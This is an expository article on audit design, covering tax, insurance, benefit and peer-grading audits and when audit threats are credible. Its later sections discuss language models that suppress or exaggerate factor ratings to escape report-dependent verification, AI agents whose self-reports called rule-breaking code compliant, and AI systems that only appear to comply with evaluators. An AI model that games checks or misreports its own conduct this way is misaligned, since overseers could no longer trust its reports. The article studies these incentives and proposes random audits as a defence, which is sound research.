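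The best audit rate can also change over time. In *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, Ravikumar and Zhang (2011) find that the best audits come in cycles when risk-averse taxpayers start with a low income and may at some point move permanently to a high one, which they can hide.

### Paying more on the claims an insurer has checked

The argument for rewards implies that insurance companies should pay more on claims they audit and find truthful, even though they usually present an audit as a threat. Fagart and Picard (1999) work out the resulting policy in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*.

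They first assume that a policyholder's dislike of a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. The best policy then pays only for losses above a threshold. The insurer pays the loss minus a fixed deductible if it has verified the claim, and otherwise subtracts an additional deductible that shrinks towards zero as the loss grows.

Suppose the ordinary deductible is $500, and claims the insurer does not check carry an additional deductible of $300 for a loss of $2,000 and $50 for a loss of $20,000. On the smaller loss, the policyholder receives $1,500 if the insurer checks his claim and $1,200 if it does not. On the larger loss, he receives $19,500 with a check and $19,450 without one. An honest claimant therefore has reason to welcome a check, especially on a moderate claim.

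Many economists think it is more realistic to assume that people mind a given gamble less when they are richer. Under this assumption, Fagart and Picard find that the best policy may pay something even on small claims, and that coverage may not rise steadily with the loss.

### A lower penalty for those who confess

An auditor can also reward honesty without an audit, by reducing the penalty for people who admit what they did. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that this can reduce the number of audits needed without weakening deterrence.

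Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 factories that might discharge waste illegally. It audits 20% of them, at a cost of $500 each, and fines the violators it catches $7,500. The expected fine for a violator is therefore $1,500, and 300 factories discharge waste because they gain more than that. The regulator then offers a reduced fine of $1,500, or slightly less, and no audit to any factory that confesses.

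A violator who stays silent saves $1,500 if he is not audited and pays an extra $6,000 if he is. With g = 1,500 and L = 6,000, the deterrence condition gives p ≥ 1,500/7,500, or 20%, so the existing audit rate is just enough to make him confess.

| | Without confessions | With confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that discharge waste | 300 | 300 |
| Factories that face a possible audit | 1,000 | 700 |
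| Audits | 200 | 140 |
| Cost of audits | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Violators who pay a fine | 60 pay $7,500 each | 300 pay $1,500 each |
| Total fines | $450,000 | $450,000 |

The same factories break the law and the regulator collects the same amount in fines, but it saves $30,000. Nobody pays the $7,500, though the regulator still has to threaten it.

Confession also removes the violators' risk. Suppose each factory owner has $10,000 and his utility is the square root of his wealth. Leaving aside the profit from the discharge, a one-in-five chance of losing $7,500 is as bad for him as a certain loss of $1,900. The regulator could therefore charge $1,900 for a confession without changing anyone's decision to discharge waste. That is $400 more than the average fine of $1,500, so the regulator would collect an extra $120,000 from the 300 violators.

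If violations differ in seriousness, the regulator should most often audit the factories that report none, just as the cheapest report gets the most audits in the village. Suppose the regulator charges $600 for admitting a minor violation and $1,500 for admitting a major one, and can fine a liar $7,500 in total. Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives audit rates of 20% for factories that report no violation, 13% for those that admit a minor one and zero for those that admit a major one.

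When audits make mistakes, a regulator needs more of them to deter false reports, so each confession saves more auditing. But if all violators confess and audits sometimes accuse the innocent, every factory fined for a false report is innocent, so the regulator would be wrong to take its findings as proof that many factories lie.

Handling confessions also costs money. In the example, each confession avoids an audit that had a 20% chance of happening, which saves $100 on average. But the regulator collects a fine after every confession, and without the confession it would have collected one from this factory only one time in five. If collecting a fine costs more than $125, the extra collections cost more than the avoided audits would have.

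The savings also depend on how the authority finds violations. If the police know that someone committed a crime but not who, one confession ends the search. But a driver who announced he was about to speed would save them nothing, because they would still need the same patrols to watch everyone else.

Kaplow and Shavell think the discounts offered for confession in practice are often too small. If a regulator audits 20% of factories and halves a $7,500 fine for those that confess, violators would have to pay $3,750 to avoid an expected fine of $1,500, so they would stay silent. Halving the fine works only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. Even with a suitable discount, some violators would stay silent because they don't know they have broken a rule, underestimate the risk of an audit, or know that an audit is unlikely to catch them.

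### Who pays for the rewards

A discount for confessing needs no budget, but a reward for passing an audit does. Suppose the auditor pays R to every reporter whom it audits and finds truthful. An honest reporter then receives pR on average. If he is risk-neutral, the deterrence condition becomes

pR ≥ (1 − p)g − pL,

p ≥ g/(g + L + R).

A unit of reward therefore deters as much as a unit of penalty. For example, if the auditor can check twenty of a hundred reports, the gain from lying is 1 and the penalty is capped at 1, all hundred reporters lie when there is no reward. A reward of 3 makes all of them honest, because it lowers the audit rate needed to deter lying to 1/(1 + 1 + 3), or 20%.

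But the auditor has to pay the reward twenty times, at a total cost of 60. A penalty of 4 would deter the same lies, and nobody would ever pay it. If reporters are risk-neutral and the law allows a sufficient penalty, the auditor has no reason to pay this reward.

The auditor can recover the money by charging every reporter a fee. Suppose a reporter can lose at most 1, including the fee. The auditor charges 0.75 and pays 3.75 to anyone who passes an audit. Honest reporters break even on average, because they have a one-in-five chance of the reward. A liar also breaks even on average, because he keeps 0.25 after the fee if he escapes an audit and loses 1 if he does not. The fees bring in 75, which is exactly enough to pay for the twenty rewards.

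This scheme deters all hundred reporters from lying without a budget or a higher cap, but it makes honest people take a large gamble. Eighty of them lose 0.75 each, while the other twenty gain 3 each after the fee. People who dislike risk would be worse off, and some might prefer not to take part. The fee also excludes anyone who cannot afford it, which matters in a benefit scheme for the poor.

### Bribes and mistakes

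A reward can also make bribing the auditor more profitable. In the fee scheme, a liar whom the auditor falsely certifies as honest ends up with 1 − 0.75 + 3.75 = 4, while an exposed liar gets −1. A liar would therefore pay up to 5 for the certificate. With a penalty of 1 and no reward, he would pay at most 2.

This objection applies equally to large penalties. With a penalty of 4 and no reward, the liar would also pay up to 5 to keep 1 instead of losing 4. At the threshold for deterrence, passing an audit is always worth g/p more than failing it, however the auditor divides that amount between penalty and reward. An auditor worried about bribes should raise p or lower g. It can also change how it pays its officials, which Mookherjee and Png studied in *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995).

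Rewards create an opportunity for corruption that penalties don't. An honest reporter has no reason to seek an audit if he can only lose from it, but he would pay to guarantee an audit that brings him 3.75. An official who chooses whom to check could sell places on the list, or demand a share of the reward before confirming that a report is true. The auditor should therefore select reports at random, outside the official's control. It must also ensure that reporters cannot earn a larger reward by exaggerating.

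When audits make mistakes, some liars collect the reward after all. Let d again be the chance that an audit exposes a lie and a the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest reporter. The required audit probability is

p ≥ g/[dg + (d − a)(L + R)].

Rewards and penalties remain interchangeable for deterrence. With d = 0.8, a = 0.05 and a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 requires an audit rate of 26.3%, and so does a penalty of 1 with a reward of 3. But an honest person whom an audit wrongly finds untruthful loses 4 under the first scheme, while under the second he loses 1 and misses a payment of 3. An auditor whose checks are unreliable therefore has good reason to prefer rewards if it can pay for them.

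### Why such rewards are rare

Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for truth might raise welfare further in their model but would be "contrary to actual practice". Cost is one likely reason such rewards are not used. Paying people for obeying the law is also harder to defend in public than fining those who break it, even when both have the same effect.

Another reason is that the auditor has to keep its promise to pay the reward, even though paying brings it no further benefit once an honest report has arrived. The thesis *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* (1998) concludes that when insurers cannot commit themselves to an audit policy, the best contract pays the same whether or not the insurer audits the claim, which is the opposite of Mookherjee and Png's conclusion.

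It is also uncertain whether people respond to rewards as the theory predicts. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, tested this online with 815 people. Each saw the result of what was in effect a coin flip and then reported it. An honest report earned about $0.50, and a lie earned about $0.50 more. Participants knew the chance of an audit and the consequences of one.

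| Audit rule | Average gain from cheating | Participants who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0.50 | 24% |
| 1% chance of audit, $1 reward | $0.49 | 27% |
| 10% chance of audit, $1 reward | $0.40 | 34% |
| 1% chance of audit, $1 penalty | $0.49 | 15% |
| 10% chance of audit, $1 penalty | $0.40 | 10% |
| 1% chance of audit, $10 reward | $0.40 | 16% |
| 1% chance of audit, $10 reward and $1 penalty | $0.39 | 7% |

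Cheating paid more on average than honesty under every rule, so no rule met the deterrence condition for someone who cares only about money. Most people were honest anyway, so the experiment measures how weak incentives affect people who have other reasons to tell the truth.

At an audit rate of 10%, the $1 reward and the $1 penalty reduced the average gain from cheating by the same amount, but more than three times as many people cheated under the reward. The small reward may even have increased cheating compared with no audit, though the evidence is weak. Henderson suggests that punishments may be more salient than rewards when people make an ethical choice, but finds no single explanation that fits all the results.

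Combined with a penalty, the large reward produced the least cheating, 7%, compared with 10% under the more frequent penalty. Each group had only 102 to 126 people, too few to distinguish those two rates reliably. Even if the two rules deter equally well, the large reward requires only a tenth of the audits. For every hundred honest reports, it saves nine audits and costs $10 in rewards, so it is cheaper if an audit costs more than about $1.11.

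## How reporters adapt to the audit rule

Reporters who know the audit rule will choose their reports with it in mind. Border and Sobel's auditor could safely check low declarations most often, because a villager who declared more to reduce the chance of an audit had to pay more tax.

Targeted audits fail if liars can move their reports out of the audited range without losing anything. Suppose a tax office charges 30% of declared income and audits everyone who declares less than $50,000. Someone who earns $80,000 can declare exactly $50,000, save $9,000 and face no audit. A cutoff does no harm under a lump-sum tax, because everyone above it owes the same amount. The sector limits that tax agencies use to select businesses for audit have a similar weakness, because a firm that learns the limits can adjust its figures until its ratios fall just inside them.

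Before making the chance of an audit depend on a report's content, an auditor should work out what a liar would lose by switching to a report that is less likely to be audited.

### Graders who skip the reading

In some large courses, students grade each other's work, and teaching assistants check a sample of the grades. A student can save effort by guessing. Suppose 80 of 100 essays deserve a pass, and reading an essay carefully always reveals the right grade. Reading an essay this way takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1, and the student loses 10 if an assistant finds that the grade he gave is wrong.

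A student who passes every essay unread is wrong one time in five, so with an audit probability of p he expects to lose 2p per essay. If the assistants check half the passes, he does just as well by reading. A student who fails every essay unread is wrong four times in five and expects to lose 8p, so the assistants need to check only one failing grade in eight. If everyone reads, the assistants check 40 of the 80 passes and on average 2.5 of the 20 fails. They would have to check 50 essays if they used a single rate for all grades.

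Checking only the failing grades, perhaps because students complain about those, would be worse than checking at random, because every lazy student grader would then give everything a passing grade.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2020) identifies the best scheme of this kind for grades that are either positive or negative. Under this scheme, a student does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the other students do. It requires less work from the assistants than an earlier scheme that checks at a fixed rate, and it can work in some courses where the earlier one cannot. But Zarkoob and colleagues point out that a more complicated rule gives students more ways to manipulate it, and that a student's chance of being checked may now depend on the grades others report.

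Some course software lets the instructor decide how assignments are selected for checking. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a system that selects them uniformly at random by default. Instructors can change this to target high grades, for example, and assistants can add checks where reviewers disagree.

### Where the lies go

A liar who can choose among several false reports will pick the one that brings the most gain after allowing for audits. Das and colleagues design their audit policy around this choice.

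Suppose a benefit office pays 1, 2 or 3, depending on what an applicant is entitled to. If an audit exposes a false claim, the applicant loses the whole payment and pays a fine of 2. When the office audits claims of 2 with probability p₂ and claims of 3 with probability p₃, a false claim is worth

2 − 4p₂ or 3 − 5p₃.

These values are the same for every liar, whatever his true entitlement. An applicant lies if the higher value exceeds what he would be paid for reporting honestly, so the people entitled to the least have the strongest incentive to lie.

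If an office audits half the claims of 2 but only a tenth of the claims of 3, a false claim of 2 is worth nothing but a false claim of 3 is still worth 2.5. Everyone entitled to less than 3 then claims 3, and the audits of claims of 2 deter nobody. The office should instead reduce the values of both false claims to about the same level. To keep everyone honest, it has to audit just over 25% of the claims of 2 and just over 40% of the claims of 3. Audit rates rise with the size of the claim here because liars overstate what they are owed, unlike the villagers, who understated what they owned.

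If audits cost money, ensuring that every report is honest may be too expensive. The table compares three policies when each audit costs 2. In group A, 50 applicants are entitled to 1, 30 to 2 and 20 to 3. In group B, the numbers are 10, 30 and 60. The total cost is the amount spent on audits plus overpayments.

| Policy | Claims of 2 audited | Claims of 3 audited | Total cost, group A | Total cost, group B |
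|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 25% | 40% | 31 | 63 |
| Those entitled to 1 claim 2 | 0 | 20% | 58 | 34 |
| No audits, so everyone claims 3 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 50 |

In group B, the office saves money by letting ten people claim 1 too much, because stopping them would require many audits of the sixty people who are entitled to 3.

Das and colleagues show that the office can come as close as it likes to the best result without searching every combination of audit rates. It needs to consider only policies under which everyone below some entitlement makes the same false claim and everyone else is honest. For each such pattern, it needs to examine only the highest and lowest audit rates that produce it. With m levels of entitlement, this leaves m² candidates, or a hundred if there are ten levels.

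These candidates do not depend on what proportion of people are entitled to each payment, so an office that does not know the proportions can try them over many rounds and increasingly use the ones that have worked well. Its average shortfall per round against the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks towards zero, even if the proportions keep changing.

### When the number of audits is fixed

An office with a fixed staff also has a lower audit rate when more people make the claims it wants to check. Keeping group A honest takes an average of 15.5 audits, 7.5 of claims of 2 and 8 of claims of 3. If the office can do only 15.5 audits and all hundred applicants claim 3, each faces a 15.5% chance of an audit. A false claim is then worth 3 − 0.775, or about 2.2, so nobody who is lying would gain by telling the truth.

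Under the same budget, therefore, the reporters may all be honest or all lie. Das and colleagues assume that they settle on the equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, that is worst for the auditor. An office that wants a guarantee must plan for the hundred claims of 3.

The budget has to exceed a threshold to rule out this outcome. With n applicants, the threshold is n times the difference between the two highest payments, divided by the total deduction for falsely claiming the highest. Here it is 100 × (3 − 2)/5, or 20 audits. If the office can do 21 audits, even a false claim made alongside ninety-nine others is worth only 1.95, so the people entitled to 2 prefer to report truthfully.

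The office also needs a rule that depends on the claims it receives. If the numbers match the honest pattern, it audits claims of 2 and 3 at the usual rates. If more than twenty people claim 3, it uses all its audits on those claims. Otherwise, it audits nobody.

If too many people claim 3, the office checks at least 21% of those claims. A liar would then do better to claim 2, which the office does not check, so this pattern cannot last. A pattern that leads to no audits cannot last either, because everyone would then claim 3. The only outcome that can last is honest reporting, which requires just 15.5 audits. The office never uses its extra capacity, but honest reporting would not be guaranteed without it.

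The rule works for a very large population in which no single claim affects the totals. It also requires the office to know the true proportions. A real group of a hundred might happen to have twenty-one honest claims of 3 instead of twenty, and the rule would react as if someone had lied. Das and colleagues leave small groups and unreliable audits to future work.

Responding to the pattern of claims brings no such benefit when the office pays for each audit and can do as many as it likes. It can then announce fixed audit rates and keep to them however many people apply. Das and colleagues prove this for penalties that rise proportionally no faster than payments, such as a fine equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed sum.

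### Explanations that a model can leave out

In all these cases, a liar who wants more money has to claim it in a report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study reports that can avoid an audit without giving up money.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, answers a question and then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the question (a "factor") influenced its answer. A factor's true influence is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. A verifier can test a rating by replacing the factor and asking the question again. Each replacement requires another query, so the verifier can test only some factors.

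In one example, the model has to choose which of two candidates a manager is more likely to hire. Candidate A, a White man of 28 with three years' experience, is punctual. Candidate B, a Black woman of 35 with five years' experience, arrives five minutes late. The employer wants someone punctual and well qualified. The model chooses A and gives the ratings below.

| Factor | Rating | True influence |
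|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

Removing the punctuality requirement changes the answer, but changing the man to an Asian woman does not. The model's answer therefore gives too much weight to the candidates' behaviour and too little to the wording of the question.

The verifier subtracts from the model's score the square of the difference between each tested rating and the share of replacements that changed the answer. If r is the rating, v the true influence and n the number of replacements, the expected loss on a tested factor is

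(r − v)² + v(1 − v)/n.

The first term measures how wrong the rating is. The second is noise, which arises because a few replacements give only a rough estimate of v. If the verifier chooses factors without regard to the ratings, the model cannot affect the noise, and its best rating is r = v.

Testing the factors that the model calls important seems a better use of a small budget. Suppose the verifier does k tests and divides them in proportion to the ratings, so that factor j receives

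pⱼ = k × rⱼ/(sum of all ratings),

and a model that rates everything zero receives no tests. An honest model still loses the noise term on each tested factor. A model that rates everything zero loses nothing, so silence pays better than honesty whenever some factor has an influence between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the hiring example, but every influence in it is 0 or 1, so the noise is zero and a silent model does only as well as an honest one. The silent model would do better if the job requirements and the wording each changed the answer half the time. With three replacements per test, the noise would be 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If the verifier did two tests, an honest model would expect to lose 0.167, while a silent one would still lose nothing.

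A bonus for every reported factor that the verifier tests would make silence less attractive, but it leads to exaggeration. With a bonus of B, a model that gives a rating of r to a factor with no influence earns B − r² when the verifier tests that factor, which is positive for any rating below √B. If B is 0.25, a rating of 0.3 earns 0.16. In the hiring example, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the best response to their bonus is to rate both identity and qualifications at about 0.39, although neither affected the answer. The rebates in the previous section avoided this problem because the auditor gave them only for reports it had found to be true, whereas this bonus is the same whether the rating is right or wrong.

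### Keeping some audits independent of the report

Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving a share α of the budget for tests that do not depend on the ratings. The verifier spreads this share evenly over all m factors and allocates the rest according to the ratings, as before. A factor rated zero then still has an αk/m chance of being tested.

To see how large α must be, suppose h of the m factors have the same influence v and the others have none. The reserved tests cost a silent model αkhv²/m more than an honest one, because its ratings are wrong. The other tests cost only the honest model, which loses (1 − α)kv(1 − v)/n through noise. Honesty beats silence when

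α > m(1 − v)/[m(1 − v) + nhv].

The table applies this formula to five factors, two of which matter.

| Influence of the two factors | Replacements per test | Share that must be independent of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.7% |

Zhang and colleagues found that 10% was enough in almost all of their test cases, which suggests that most of the influences they measured were close to 0 or 1. If many factors have a moderate influence, a verifier needs to reserve more than 10%. The number of tests, k, cancels out of the formula, so a verifier can lower the required share by running fewer tests with more replacements in each.

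The formula compares honesty only with complete silence, so a model may still benefit from smaller distortions. Suppose the verifier does one test, reserves half the budget and uses three replacements, and the two factors that matter have an influence of 0.5. An honest model has an expected loss of 0.058. It can reduce this to 0.053 by rating each of the three irrelevant factors at 0.1 instead of zero, which draws tests away from the noisy factors. Honest reporting is certain to be best only if all the tests are independent of the ratings.

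### Tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on five models, three from the Qwen series and two from DeepSeek. They used 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

- BBQ contains questions designed to reveal social bias.
- GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.
- HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts from different paragraphs.
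- StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

When reporters had no incentive to mislead, the accuracy of their ratings still varied widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.97 for the mathematical problems but 0.46 for StrategyQA. In one BBQ question, Helen did badly in the mathematical part of an interview and John did well. Asked who was good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John. It had rated both gender and qualifications at zero, but changing either one changed its answer. A verifier that followed the ratings would not have tested either factor.

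Such an error need not be strategic, and random tests find non-strategic errors too. In another case, removing any one of ten paragraphs changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer, but its report gave all the importance to a single paragraph. Zhang and colleagues think this was a mistake about what the answer depended on rather than a strategy.

AI agents can also misreport their own conduct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by such agents, found that 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. A log that the agents could not access recorded all their actions, so the researchers did not have to rely on these reports.

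To examine the incentives separately, Zhang and colleagues used the influences measured in 4,000 cases to calculate the ratings a perfectly rational agent would give.

| Audit rule | Factors suppressed | Factors exaggerated | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests follow the ratings | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Tests follow the ratings, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Tests are independent of the ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |

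The 63.1% of truthful ratings in the top row were probably for factors with no influence, for which zero was the right rating, because the agent exaggerated exactly the same share of factors once it could earn a bonus. If so, the agent suppressed nearly every factor that mattered. Some of this suppression may only reflect how the calculation resolved ties, since staying silent about an influence of 0 or 1 is no better for the agent than reporting it truthfully.

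In a smaller sample of 600 cases, reserving 10% of the tests made 98.4% of the ratings truthful. Two other scoring formulas gave the same figure, so the benefit does not depend on squaring the errors.

The real models then chose from a list of possible reports, including a truthful one, one that rated everything zero and one that exaggerated everything. The prompt described the audit rule and told them to maximise their expected reward. When it also showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose the all-zero report if the tests followed the ratings, and the truthful report otherwise. When the models had to work out the rewards themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often and adapted much less to the audit rule.

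This mainly shows that the models can find the largest number in a list when told to, not that they would start hiding factors on their own. A repeated version, in which the models saw their scores after each round, comes closer to testing this. Suppression increased when the tests followed the ratings, and the effect was clearer over twenty rounds for the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, not its eventual size.

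Training on the scores could have a different result. In these experiments, the payoffs and feedback appeared only in the prompt and did not change the model. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. If low ratings lead to fewer tests and smaller losses, training can encourage silence even if the model never works out why silence is rewarded. A model that ignores an audit rule in its prompt could therefore still adapt to the same rule in training, so targeted audits need to be tested separately there.

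### Penalties that encourage hiding

Reporters may also be able to make their lies harder to detect, at a cost. In Das and colleagues' model, a higher penalty never harms the auditor if reporters cannot hide their lies, because the auditor can cut the audit rate in proportion. If reporters can hide their lies, whether a higher penalty can harm the auditor depends on how well hiding works against infrequent audits.

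Suppose one reporter can gain 1 from a lie and another can gain 3. Either can spend 0.8 on hiding the lie. At an audit rate of 20%, hiding reduces the chance of exposure to 10%. The table shows what each reporter does if hiding always halves the chance of exposure, and if it always lowers that chance by ten percentage points.

| Audit rate | Penalty | If hiding halves the chance | If hiding removes ten points |
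|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | The reporter who gains 3 lies openly | The reporter who gains 3 lies openly |
| 20% | 9 | The reporter who gains 3 lies and hides it | The reporter who gains 3 lies and hides it |
| 10% | 9 | The reporter who gains 3 lies openly | Both lie and hide it |

Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 without changing the audit rate deters neither reporter from anything he did before. The reporter who gains 3 now finds hiding worthwhile, so the auditor catches him half as often. The auditor also takes less from him on average, 1.2 instead of 1.4, because the higher penalty does not make up for the missed lies.

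If hiding halves the chance of exposure, the auditor can avoid this by cutting the audit rate to 10%. But if hiding instead lowers that chance by ten percentage points, the same cut makes a hidden lie completely safe. Even the reporter who gains 1 then lies, since he keeps 0.2 after paying for hiding. A large penalty with few audits is then worse than a moderate penalty with more audits.

A high enough penalty still deters everyone. At an audit rate of 20%, a penalty of 19 stops both reporters from lying, whether or not they can hide the lie. The largest penalty the auditor can impose is therefore most likely to be the wrong choice when it is large enough to make hiding a lie worthwhile but too small to deter lying.

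*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that multiply or die out depending on how well they do in human evaluations. In its numerical example, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, and evaluators wrongly penalise a compliant system one time in ten. Merely appearing to comply reduces growth by 15% but avoids all penalties. Systems that openly pursue their own ends grow fastest if the penalty is below about 0.123, on a scale where 1 eliminates a penalised system's growth. Compliant systems grow fastest between 0.123 and 0.556. Above that range, systems that only appear to comply grow fastest.

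The upper limit exists because evaluators make mistakes. Without false accusations, complying would always cost 10% and appearing to comply 15%, so no penalty could make appearing to comply more attractive. Halving the error rate to 5% would be enough to raise the limit above 1. The calculation is theoretical, but it adds to the case for accurate audits. When an honest reporter is as likely as anyone to be punished by mistake, a heavier penalty gives him a reason to invest in looking honest as well.

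## Making the threat of an audit believable

Most of the schemes above assume that the auditor announces its audit rates and keeps to them. But if a scheme deters every lie, its audits find nothing, so once the reports are in, the auditor would do better to cancel the audits. Reporters who foresee this will lie. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) call such announcements "empty threats" and work out what happens when nobody believes them.

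### The game without commitment

Suppose 1,000 people file tax returns. Of these, 450 owe only a basic tax. The other 550 owe 1 more, but can avoid paying it by filing a low report. If an audit catches them, they pay the tax office the missing 1 plus a penalty of 4. Each audit costs the office 0.5. After everyone files, the office decides which low reports to audit. It never audits high reports, because nobody gains by overstating what they owe.

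If everyone were honest, the office would audit nobody. But then all 550 would lie, 55% of the low reports would be false, and an audit would bring in 2.75 on average. At that rate of return the office would audit every low report, and nobody would lie. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides are indifferent. The reporters are indifferent at the usual threshold, p = g/(g + L), which is 20%. The office is indifferent when an audit brings in exactly what it costs. If m is the share of low reports that are false and c is the cost of an audit, this means

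m(g + L) = c,

m = c/(g + L) = 0.5/5 = 10%.

So 50 of the 550 lie, which makes 500 low reports in all. The office audits 100 of these reports and catches ten liars, who pay a total of 50, just enough to cover the cost of the audits.

If the office could commit to an audit rate of 20%, or slightly more, nobody would lie. The office would do 90 audits instead of 100 and keep 505 on top of the basic tax instead of 500. Without commitment, it cannot hold the rate even slightly above 20%, because everyone would then be honest and the office would want to stop auditing.

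Graetz and colleagues also allow for people who never lie, whatever the incentives. If 100 of the 550 would consider lying, half of them do, and if all 550 would, one in eleven does. Both cases produce 50 liars, because audits just pay for themselves at that number. If fewer than 50 would consider lying, they all lie and the office audits nobody. In this model, a decline in honesty need not increase evasion, though Graetz and colleagues warn against basing policy on such a simple model.

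If the cost of an audit doubles to 1, the office does more audits, about 112 instead of 100. It still checks 20% of the low reports, but there are more of them because 20% are now false. If the tax at stake rises from 1 to 2, lying becomes more tempting, but catching a liar also brings in more. The audit rate rises to 33%, and the share of false reports falls to 8.3%.

### Who receives the penalty

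Who receives the penalty makes no difference with commitment, since nobody pays it, but it matters a great deal without commitment. Suppose the office recovers the missing tax, but the penalty goes to another part of the government or is a suspended licence, which brings in no money. An audit then breaks even only if m × g = c, so half the low reports have to be false.

| Penalty | Who receives it | Audit rate for low reports | False low reports | Liars | Office keeps | Office would keep with commitment |
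|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The office | 20% | 10% | 50 | 500 | 505 |
| 9 | The office | 10% | 5% | 24 | 526 | 528 |
| 4 | Someone else or nobody | 20% | 50% | 450 | 100 | 505 |
| 9 | Someone else or nobody | 10% | 50% | 450 | 100 | 528 |

If the office collects the penalty, raising it reduces both audits and lies. If the office doesn't collect it, a higher penalty reduces only audits, because it makes each liar more afraid of an audit but gives the office no more reason to do one. Commitment is worth 5 to the office in the first row and 405 in the third.

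The trouble an audit causes the taxpayer works like a penalty that nobody collects. If he loses time and fees worth 1 in an audit, the audit rate in the first row falls to one in six, and 10% of the low reports are still false.

Letting the auditor keep the penalties makes its threat to audit more believable. But it also gives the auditor a reason to treat honest mistakes as lies, so someone else should decide disputed cases.

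Rebates have the opposite effect. Suppose the office has to pay 1 to each person whom an audit finds truthful, so that it loses 1.5 on every audit of an honest report. It will then audit only if at least a quarter of the low reports are false, and the number of liars rises from 50 to 150. The audit rate that deters lying stays at 20%, because the office never checks high reports and so people who admit to owing the extra 1 never receive the rebate. An auditor who cannot commit should not promise rewards for honesty. Likewise, under Border and Sobel's Proposition 4, an auditor has no reason to audit at random if nobody believes it will pay refunds.

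### Many incomes and other contracts

*Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, an early version of a model Reinganum and Wilde published in 1986, drops the assumption that everyone faces the same chance of detection. In the published model, income can take any value in a range, and the tax office again audits at random only where an audit would bring in just enough to cover its cost.

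Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the penalty is 75% of the evaded tax and an audit costs $1,050. Each hidden dollar that the office discovers brings in 52.5 cents in tax and penalty, so an audit breaks even when it uncovers $2,000, and everyone hides exactly that amount. The office could work out anyone's income by adding $2,000 to the income he reports, but it still has to audit him to collect the money.

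The audit rate falls as reported income rises. If the highest income is $100,000, the office audits about 57% of people who report $50,000, 36% of those who report $96,000 and nobody who reports $98,000. Someone who earns $52,000 gains almost nothing on average by hiding $2,000, because the expected cost of an audit cancels out almost all the tax he saves. Someone who earns $100,000 can hide the same amount, save $600 and face no risk of an audit. If the office commits to a cutoff instead, people below the cutoff tell the truth and only those above it understate their income.

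A cutoff cannot last unless inspectors are committed to following it. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, point out that under a cutoff the inspectors never catch anyone, because every cheat reports exactly the cutoff or slightly more. Inspectors who want to find evasion would leave the low reports alone and check those at the cutoff.

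Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, considers a buyer who chooses both the contract and the audit rate, and a supplier who knows his costs and is tempted to exaggerate them. A buyer who can commit to audits orders less from a supplier who reports high costs, because a smaller order makes lying less profitable. But a smaller order also gives the buyer less reason to audit, since exposing a lie would recover less. Khalil finds that a buyer who cannot commit should order more than one who can. Even then, some suppliers with low costs lie.

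### Giving someone else the decision

A government can make its threat of an audit believable by handing audit decisions to someone with different interests. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, assume that the public can verify only aggregate figures about audits, not how the government divides its audit budget between different kinds of report. A government that promises to meet certain aggregates but runs the audits itself does worse than one with full commitment. It can match full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager and paying him according to the same aggregates.

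Delegating audits to a manager helps because it changes the decision-maker's incentives. A government that has promised a total number of audits can still move them to wherever they bring in the most money. A manager need not share that interest if his pay does not rise with the proceeds of individual audits.

This works for a manager whose decisions visibly affect the totals, but not for thousands of inspectors. One inspector who skips his audits hardly changes the national figures, so a bonus based on them gives him little reason to work. INPS, the Italian social security institute that Di Porto and colleagues studied, pays its inspectors a premium based on the unpaid taxes recovered in their whole region, and has never withheld it from any region.

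### Paying for audits in advance

An auditor saves nothing by cancelling an audit that it has already paid for. In the formula m = c/(g + L), the share of false reports, m, falls to zero as the audit cost, c, does. A tax office could therefore hire its inspectors before the returns arrive, on contracts that don't let it dismiss them or give them other work.

The budget has to be large enough, however, because each additional liar lowers the audit rate for the others, as in the benefit office with a fixed staff. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) calculates how large it must be. In the example with 1,000 taxpayers, all 550 people who can lie do so if the office can afford fewer than 90 audits. If it can afford between 90 and 200, all 550 lying is still a stable outcome, although there may be others. To rule that outcome out, the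 office needs a budget for more than 200 audits.

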